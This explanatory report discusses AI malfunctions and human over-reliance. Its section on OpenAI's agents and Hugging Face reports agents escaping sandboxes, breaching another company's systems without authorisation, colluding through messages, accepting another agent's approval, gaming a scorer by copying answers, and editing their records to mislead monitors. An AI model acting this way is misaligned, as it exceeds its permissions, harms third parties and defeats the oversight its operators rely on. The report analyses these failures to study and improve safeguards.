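OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked useful when tested separately. One added a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score probably rewarded agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main score that had limited flattery. This early assessment came from the company alone.

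The update then passed almost every check before release. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company released the update because the users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

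The training and the user trial both depended on whether people liked the answers, so the trial was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please them too much. The expert testers provided an independent check because they used a different kind of evidence. Only they noticed anything wrong, but OpenAI overruled them.

### Long conversations

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long time, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company also said that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

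Longer conversations are more likely to include a safety failure, even if the safeguards don't weaken along the way. Suppose a safety feature fails on 0.1% of turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1% over ten turns and about 39% over 500 turns (1 − 0.999^500). Some people talk to a chatbot every day for months, so 500 turns is not an extreme case.

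Real turns aren't independent, so the 39% estimate could be too high or too low. If failures cluster in a few unusual conversations, fewer than 39% of long conversations will contain one, but those that do may contain many. If the failure rate rises as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI's account implies, the chance of at least one failure is higher. With a rate of 0.1% per turn for the first 250 turns and 0.5% for the next 250, it is about 78%. A test of single questions would measure the 0.1% rate but not the rise. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same criticism of single-turn tests, and add that a system with stored memory can carry a problem from one conversation into the next.

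On the day OpenAI published its statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco. They claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and, in a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product.

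The August statement does not settle the dispute, because it concerns a general weakness. The family would still have to establish that the weakness affected these conversations and contributed to the death. OpenAI's defence is also hard to assess from outside. A safety feature for people in crisis exists because some users will be in crisis, so their distress alone can't make the use unforeseeable.

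In January 2026 a judge ordered that this case be coordinated with others. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, though other reports give 12. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI said in February that the families' lawyers planned to file more cases, and asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out important facts. On 4 August 2026, about a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

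### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran many agents, each in a sandbox without internet access. The agents got out of their sandboxes, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained some private data and login credentials. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

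Nobody at OpenAI had asked its models to breach Hugging Face's systems, so the incident is a large example of models acting beyond what anyone authorised. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, and many of these had written in their working notes that it was outside their task. Some agents declined to take part. Another hesitated because the action was unauthorised, but continued when a different agent posted a message approving it, although no person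 had given permission.

Much of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something against the rules.

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. OpenAI names the search for answers online as a main motive, while METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. By then, many of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

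Several safety features were missing or failed at once. OpenAI had left out the filters that its customers' systems have because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It had also left out the standing instructions and the software that reviews risky actions. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. The sandboxes were the main remaining barrier, and they all depended on the same service for installing software, which had flaws that nobody knew about.

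Staff had several chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
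| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert led staff to a serious break-in at the shared service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
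| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Staff traced it to the agents, stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

As in the calculation, a shared cause removed several layers of protection at once, in this case the decision to exempt a test from the usual safeguards. OpenAI's technical report concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that work independently. The company also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident.

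METR's report is the better check on what the agents did, but it does not investigate the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

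METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made parts of the record show a different command from the one they had run. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Even so, a monitor that reads an agent's record is a weak protection if the agent can edit that record.

### Whether better models malfunction less

The best evidence of improvement comes from the chatbot cases. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a later update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, produced 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI has since added summaries of safety-related context for the model to draw on. On GPT-5.5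 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, it measured a 39% improvement in safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm and a 52% improvement in cases of harm to others.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them all with its own tests against its own standard. The figures are also relative, so a reader can't tell how many people still get a bad answer without knowing the starting rate. If a cut of 65 to 80% applied to the feature that fails on 0.1% of turns, for example, the chance of at least one failure in 500 turns would fall from 39% to between 10% and 16%.

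The Hugging Face evidence suggests the opposite. An experimental research model, which OpenAI describes as highly capable, did most of the damage. More complicated cheating and serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, an agent asked to rebuild a piece of software found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high score. A weaker model would have been less able to find a way to copy the original, so the same flaw in the training would have done less harm.

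OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' versions have. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that these additions can matter as much as the model itself. It also means that a developer can't judge a product's safety from the behaviour of the model alone, or the model's safety from the behaviour of the product.

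In response to the incident, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the training that rewards high-scoring answers, on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned training run while it used smaller ones to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The pause suggests caution, but it doesn't show whether newer models stray more often than older ones.

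Chatbots can improve while agents cause new trouble, because developers are getting better at reducing the failures they know about, but more capable systems work for longer, with more tools, and can fail in ways nobody has tested. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of its turns and an agent on only 0.02% of its steps. Over 5,000 steps, the agent has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, compared with 39% for the chatbot over 500 turns. The agent's failures are also actions, so each may do more damage. Malfunctions per answer are therefore likely to fall as models improve, but the harm per malfunction could rise, and current evidence doesn't establish which effect is larger.

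### Stopping a malfunction

The best time to find a malfunction is before release, but finding rare failures takes many tests. Testers need about 3,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 answers. If the fault appears only late in long conversations, they have to run thousands of long conversations. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had begun simulating extended conversations about mental health. After the GPT-4o update, it had also promised to let concerns about a model's personality or honesty block a release even when test results are good. If that rule had existed in April 2025, the expert testers' doubts might have stopped the update.

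Neumann and Singh argue that developers should also test the parts of a system together, since tests of individual parts miss how they interact. The Hugging Face case shows that testing itself can be dangerous. The research model that caused most of the trouble was never meant for the public, so a safety check only at release would have come too late.

Limits on what a system can do reduce the damage when testing misses something. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions and that separate software decide whether to allow them. A low-risk action could go ahead automatically, a riskier one would need a person's approval, and the most serious would need an independent check. Under this design, the power company's assistant could look up a payment date on its own, but it could not cut off anyone's electricity, however badly it malfunctioned.

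Monitoring finds what gets past these limits, but it helps only if somebody has the duty and the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw the activity and traced it correctly, but let the test continue. When the most serious alerts arrive, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. However, false alarms will interrupt a good deal of harmless research, which may in time tempt staff to dismiss alerts too quickly.

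A provider that controls a closed model can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within five days of starting its release. Withdrawal stops further harm from the model's answers, but it can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. It helps even less with damage an agent has already done. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the research model but still had to rebuild some of its own systems, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in and the stolen data.

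Reporting an incident can help the people affected find out what happened to them. Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the companies could see that they were probably investigating the same incident. If either had kept quiet, making that connection might have taken much longer.

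Companies may be reluctant to let outsiders investigate if they expect a harsh report. METR acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, it also wants later investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, question staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. OpenAI has now described such signs in its own account, but it decided for itself whether to look for them and publish them.

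## Over-reliance: how checking and skill decline over time

Several protections against malfunction depend on a person, such as a manager who approves a risky action or an engineer who responds to an alert. They work only if that person can notice when something is wrong. People can lose this ability while a system is working well, and the better it works, the less practice they get at spotting its mistakes.

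### Heavy use and over-reliance

Reliance is appropriate when people's trust in a system matches its reliability. Someone who accepts nearly everything from a system that is nearly always right has good reason to rely on it heavily. Over-reliance shows up when the system is wrong, so the most direct measure is the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

The overall acceptance rate can hide over-reliance. Suppose the power company's system marks 100 homes for disconnection and 10 of the marks are mistakes. Two clerks, Maria and Tom, each review all 100 and approve 95. Maria approves all 90 correct marks and 5 of the 10 mistakes, so her over-reliance, measured as the share of mistakes she approves, is 50%. Tom rejects 5 correct marks and approves all 10 mistakes, so his is 100%.

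In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, since people may also accept an output to save time or effort. They add that agreeing with a system isn't always relying on it, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Some experiments therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the system's advice, then count how often they switch.

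These measures suit yes-or-no decisions better than conversations with a chatbot. A user may accept one sentence of a reply, reject the next and still adopt its framing of the problem. Advice about a career or a marriage may have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

### Bias, complacency and lost skill

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described the problem decades before chatbots. In 1983 Bainbridge observed that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions (recounted in Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse".

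Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. People with this bias also tend to miss problems that the system doesn't flag. Complacency means checking a system less carefully when it usually works. A person who has lost the skill needed for the task will miss an error even when looking carefully.

A manager can separate these problems by testing the clerk without the system's list. If the clerk then finds the mistakes, she had been deferring to the list or not paying attention. If she can't find them, she has lost the skill or never had it, and telling her to be more careful won't help. Skills also decline unevenly. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

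### How good results wear down checking

The decline can feed itself. For the clerk who signs off disconnections, it might go like this:

1. The list is right for months, so she opens fewer accounts.
2. With less practice, she forgets what a mistake looks like, such as a payment credited to the wrong customer.
3. She now misses mistakes even in the accounts she does open.
4. Fewer mistakes come to light, so the system seems more reliable than before, and she opens fewer accounts still.

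Suppose the system marks 1,000 homes a month and gets 50 wrong. If the clerk catches 60% of the mistakes, she sees 30 and may conclude that the system is 97% accurate. If she catches only 10%, she sees 5 and may conclude that it is 99.5% accurate. The system is 95% accurate in both cases, so her trust has risen because her checking has become worse. Customer complaints could correct her impression, but only after somebody has lost electricity.

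This can happen even if she isn't lazy. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient even though repeated delegation erodes the skill.

Harm to customers depends on both the system and the clerk, because the rate of uncaught errors is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss.

| Model's accuracy | Share of errors people catch | Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs |
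|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 40 |
| 95% | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 20% | 40 |
| 95% | 10% | 45 |
| 97% | 0% | 30 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 |

Replacing a 90% accurate model with a 95% accurate one halves the uncaught errors if people keep checking as well as before. If they catch only 10% of errors instead of 60%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 4% to 4.5%. But the table also shows that a model more than 96% accurate leaves fewer uncaught errors than the original arrangement even if nobody checks anything. The calculation counts all errors as equal, though, and a good clerk might have caught the most serious ones, such as a disconnection at a home with an oxygen machine.

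An organisation can lose its ability to check work even when its managers see the loss coming. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated tool to check work and decides how much practice to pay for so that its staff can check too. While the tool works, improving it makes each extra unit of human skill less valuable, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, staff detect 86.8% of errors with the weakest tool and 99.3% with the best. When the tool first fails, staff who had worked with the weakest tool detect 75.0% of errors, but those who had worked with the best detect only 21.5%. Retraining starts at once and narrows the gap between the two groups to 6 percentage points within ten periods. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from a workplace, but they illustrate how sensible cost-cutting could leave an organisation badly prepared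 for a failure.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

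Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who got sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who got partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

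The training did not protect these doctors, although it covered exactly this risk and they were free to ignore the model. The trial had no group without a model, so it doesn't show whether doctors with a fallible assistant do worse than doctors alone. Real models are also probably wrong in fewer than half of cases, and the frequent errors in the trial may have put some doctors on their guard.

Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, did measure how they performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without it. An AI assistant can therefore help or harm, depending on how often it is wrong.

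Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions were enough to make even this group wrong most of the time when the suggestion was wrong, so the first step of the clerk's decline can happen within one session.

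The share can be lower in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces. Doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 10%. None of these older experiments used a language model. A fluent, confident explanation might well persuade people more than a bare label, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

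### Learning with an assistant

An experienced doctor can lose a skill, but a beginner who delegates from the start may never acquire it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic that tested this for programmers. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as 52 mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python at least weekly. They all had to learn Trio, a Python library new to them. They completed two tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

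The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that wrote its own code averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic found the largest gap on questions about debugging (working out why code fails), the skill a programmer most needs to supervise an AI assistant. The company sells such assistants, so the result ran against its commercial interest. However, the quiz tested material that people had just been introduced to, so it provides little evidence of how their other skills change over the years.

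The effect of AI assistance on skill seems to depend heavily on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several randomised experiments with conflicting results. In one set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. With a loss of that size, the average person who had used AI would score below about two-thirds of those who hadn't. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

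In contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

In both experiments the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints and explanations may have been keener or more able, and might have learned more anyway. It is still plausible that this kind of help improved their learning, because someone who asks for an explanation has to do the next step alone.

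Good results with the assistant can also hide the loss. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. The students with AI took 5.9 minutes on the third task, and the others took 11.4. But right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. People can be expected to forget code they didn't write, but they may still have to repair it.

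*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Their speed with AI was a poor guide to their speed alone, so a teacher or manager who sees only the assisted work would tend to overrate the person.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

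The best-known field evidence concerns an image system, not a language model. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

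The study, published in a *Lancet* journal, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

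The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is unclear. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the three months after the change, compared with 795 before, so doctors may have been hurried and the patients may have differed in ways the study didn't record. The centres that had found the most adenomas also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when a high figure returns to normal.

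Another reason for doubt is that doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on, in 25.3% of examinations compared with 28.4% before the change, though this difference was not significant. Lost skill alone would explain this only if the software failed to make up for it. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the detection rate both with and without the software.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But the doctors' experience also makes it less likely that AI destroyed their skills in that time, especially as they still did nearly half of their examinations without it. Loss of attention is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and focused when it is off.

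Newer field studies follow people for longer, but they are no easier to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger sign of AI use generally improved more slowly. This didn't hold for people on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI, possibly because they use AI to practise more rather than less.

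In a field study described in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time even though they knew it was imperfect. That fits the start of the clerk's story, but it doesn't show that the professionals' judgement got worse. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reported that some junior staff feared they couldn't do parts of the job without AI, while others had used it to learn new skills.

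### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for comfort. Recent surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The share of wrong outputs is a poor measure of this kind of over-reliance, because a comforting reply usually isn't right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues call emotional reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy, so affection for a chatbot alone doesn't count.

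Their taxonomy, from November 2026, lists 14 behaviours that may point to over-reliance separately from 35 kinds of harm, which lets researchers test whether the two occur together. After removing conversations that were only role-play, the researchers applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. The list includes less worrying behaviours, such as sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a companion with experiences of its own. More worrying behaviours were rare. In five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to other people, and in one, a user returned compulsively to the chatbot. Visible harm, such as distress linked to the chatbot, appeared in 12 conversations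 (10.5%). Five conversations contained about 61% of all the messages with any of the listed behaviours.

In 13 conversations, users let the chatbot judge emotionally important questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. These cases most resemble the over-reliance of the clerk or the doctor, because the users give up a judgement that the chatbot has little basis for making when it has only their side of the story.

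Several users seemed to have nobody else to turn to. When one chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and that she was starting to hate herself. The advice was sensible, but a rule requiring chatbots to refer users elsewhere would not have changed the conversation.

The study can't establish whether the chatbots caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may both use them more and feel worse. It also provides little evidence of how dependence grows, since half of the chat histories with timestamps covered less than about two and a half hours. The researchers could see only harm that users mentioned in the chat, and people who agree to donate private conversations may not be typical.

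Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companion services respond to repeated and combined behaviours rather than to single messages. Open-weight models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well in tests where one message in five contained the behaviour. Most of the behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, so the models would raise more false alarms there for each case they found.

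### Calculators, short studies and better models

People have handed skills to machines before without much harm. Few adults miss being fast at long division, for example. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance* argues that language models differ from calculators, which are highly reliable, replace one narrow skill, and are mostly used where mistakes do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and they cover reading, writing and judgement, which people also need for checking the models. This argument is convincing for now, but it depends on how reliable the models are. It is weakest for narrow tasks that a model has done almost perfectly for years, and people may be right to let those skills go.

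A stronger objection, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that the field evidence for lost skill consists of one contested observational study, a comparison with aviation, and some small or correlational findings, while a large body of evidence from earlier technologies points the other way. The paper also notes that a randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of colonoscopy software, which makes it odd that doctors would come to depend on it.

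The claim is about decline over years, but many of the experiments lasted an hour or a week. They measure the first steps, reduced checking and weaker learning, and nobody has yet followed the same people through every step. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute some of the missing evidence to poor measurement methods and argue for acting before the harm is certain. Their argument is a reason to measure now, but it isn't evidence that lasting harm has occurred.

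Better models could also make the problem disappear, as the table's rows for 97% and 99% accuracy suggest. But errors become harder to notice as the rest of a model's output becomes more convincing, and average accuracy is a poor guide to unusual cases. A model might be 99% accurate on ordinary accounts and 60% accurate after the company changes its tariffs. The clerk who stopped checking when the model was more accurate would probably not notice the change.

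There is strong evidence that people defer to wrong advice, and good evidence that delegating a task weakens short-term learning. The evidence that experienced professionals lose lasting skill is much weaker. It supports inexpensive precautions in most workplaces, and expensive ones where a failure could kill people.

### Keeping people able to check

Asking a model to explain its answers has not reliably stopped people from trusting wrong ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers, though the estimates were very imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A model's stated confidence is little better if it is "high" for nearly every answer, as it was in the psychiatric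 triage test.

Uncertainty signals from outside the model look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors with training in AI. They assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a percentage rating produced by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

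If wrong advice reduced doctors' performance as much in this trial as in the Pakistani trial, the signals recovered about half of the loss. The extra cost is small, since the signals only require running three more models for each case. But if all the models share a mistake, the light will be green when the doctor most needs a warning, and people could stop questioning a reliable light.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such "cognitive forcing functions", along with smaller obstacles like an extra click. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites evidence that active checking can reduce complacency when a task is demanding. But there is less direct evidence for making people answer first than for the traffic light, and it uses up much of the time the tool was meant to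 save.

Sampling would take less time. If an account takes five minutes to review, the clerk needs about 83 hours to judge all 1,000 on her own, but only about 8 hours to judge 100 chosen at random. She would catch only about 5 of the 50 mistakes, but the manager would learn roughly how often the system is wrong. Adding a few known mistakes to the list would show how many the clerk misses, which the manager can't reliably learn from customer complaints. A clerk who knows about the planted mistakes may also look harder.

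Skills needed in an emergency require practice without the tool. Gan and Gan describe American rules that already require such practice in some jobs. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days. A study of 126 airline pilots supports such rules, since recent practice predicted their manual flying better than total flying experience did.

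In Gan and Gan's model, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure adds nothing to costs with the weaker tools but about 15% with the best one. Training also has to begin early. If it takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each, the organisation needs to start with 37% more skill than it will need. In an emergency, it can raise detection simply by telling staff to reject anything doubtful. In the example, detection rose from 21.5% to 50.6% when staff wrongly rejected 20% of sound work instead of 5%.

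Hours of practice alone are a weak guarantee that people will keep their skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year. A similar test for the clerk would have her check accounts with known mistakes, without a list from the system. If she missed too many, the company would have to retrain her or stop counting her signature as a check.

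## Accountability: who answers when people only approve what a model decides

When the power company cuts off the wrong home, the customer can find the name of the clerk who signed the order. But if she signed it without opening his account, she can't tell him why his power was cut off.

Accountability for a decision means that an identifiable person or body must explain it, could have changed it, and bears the consequences. A signature shows that someone approved the decision, but any of these elements may still be missing.

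The person whose name is on a document may not have written or even reviewed it. In a New York lawsuit described in Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One document with his typed signature still contained a line in which an AI tool offered a more coherent version of the text.

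A clerk who can say only that the system listed the account cannot explain the decision, and the customer has no reasoning to challenge. The clerk may also be unable to change the decision in practice, for example if approving takes one click but every rejection requires a written justification and a talk with her manager. Punishment can fall on the wrong person too, as when the company disciplines the clerk but not the manager who decided how many accounts she had to review each day.

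### Two hundred decisions in 480 minutes

Suppose a model drafts 200 decisions a day on welfare claims, and one reviewer has to approve them. In an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each draft. If a proper check, which includes reading the claimant's file, takes 10 minutes, she can check 48 drafts, or 24%. She signs the other 152 without a proper check.

The table assumes that the model gets 5% of its drafts wrong, or 10 a day, and that a real check always finds the mistake. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is optimistic.

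| How the office checks 200 drafts | Drafts checked | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that reach claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, drafts chosen at random | 24% | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| One reviewer, riskiest drafts first, if these include half of the mistakes | 24% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Two reviewers, drafts chosen at random | 48% | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Five reviewers | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

The office has a strong reason not to hire five reviewers. If writing a decision from scratch takes 15 minutes, 200 decisions take just over six people. Checking every draft properly takes a little over four people, which saves a third of the labour. Having one person sign everything saves 84%, and most of that saving comes from leaving out the checks.

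The meaning of her signature on the other 152 decisions depends on what the office tells people. If the office tells claimants that an official reviewed their case, the signature is a false statement. The signature might mean only that she was on duty, which is true but of no use to a claimant.

People can honestly sign for work they haven't fully checked. Accountants sign an opinion on a company's accounts after testing only a sample of its transactions, but they choose the sample by known rules and readers know that they sampled. The benefits office could similarly have its reviewer check a random sample of drafts. Over 20 working days, she would check 960 drafts and find about 48 mistakes, which would put the model's error rate between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%. Her manager would then know that about 150 wrong decisions a month were reaching claimants. The manager should sign for the unchecked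 decisions, because only the manager can hire another reviewer or slow the flow of drafts.

### The responsibility gap

The idea that a machine's mistakes can leave nobody to blame is older than chatbots. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about machines that learn, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
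2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator answers for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and society as a whole bears their cost.
3. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it runs. Its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it.
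4. Often the operator can't supervise it either, because the machine is faster or has more information, or because supervision costs too much.
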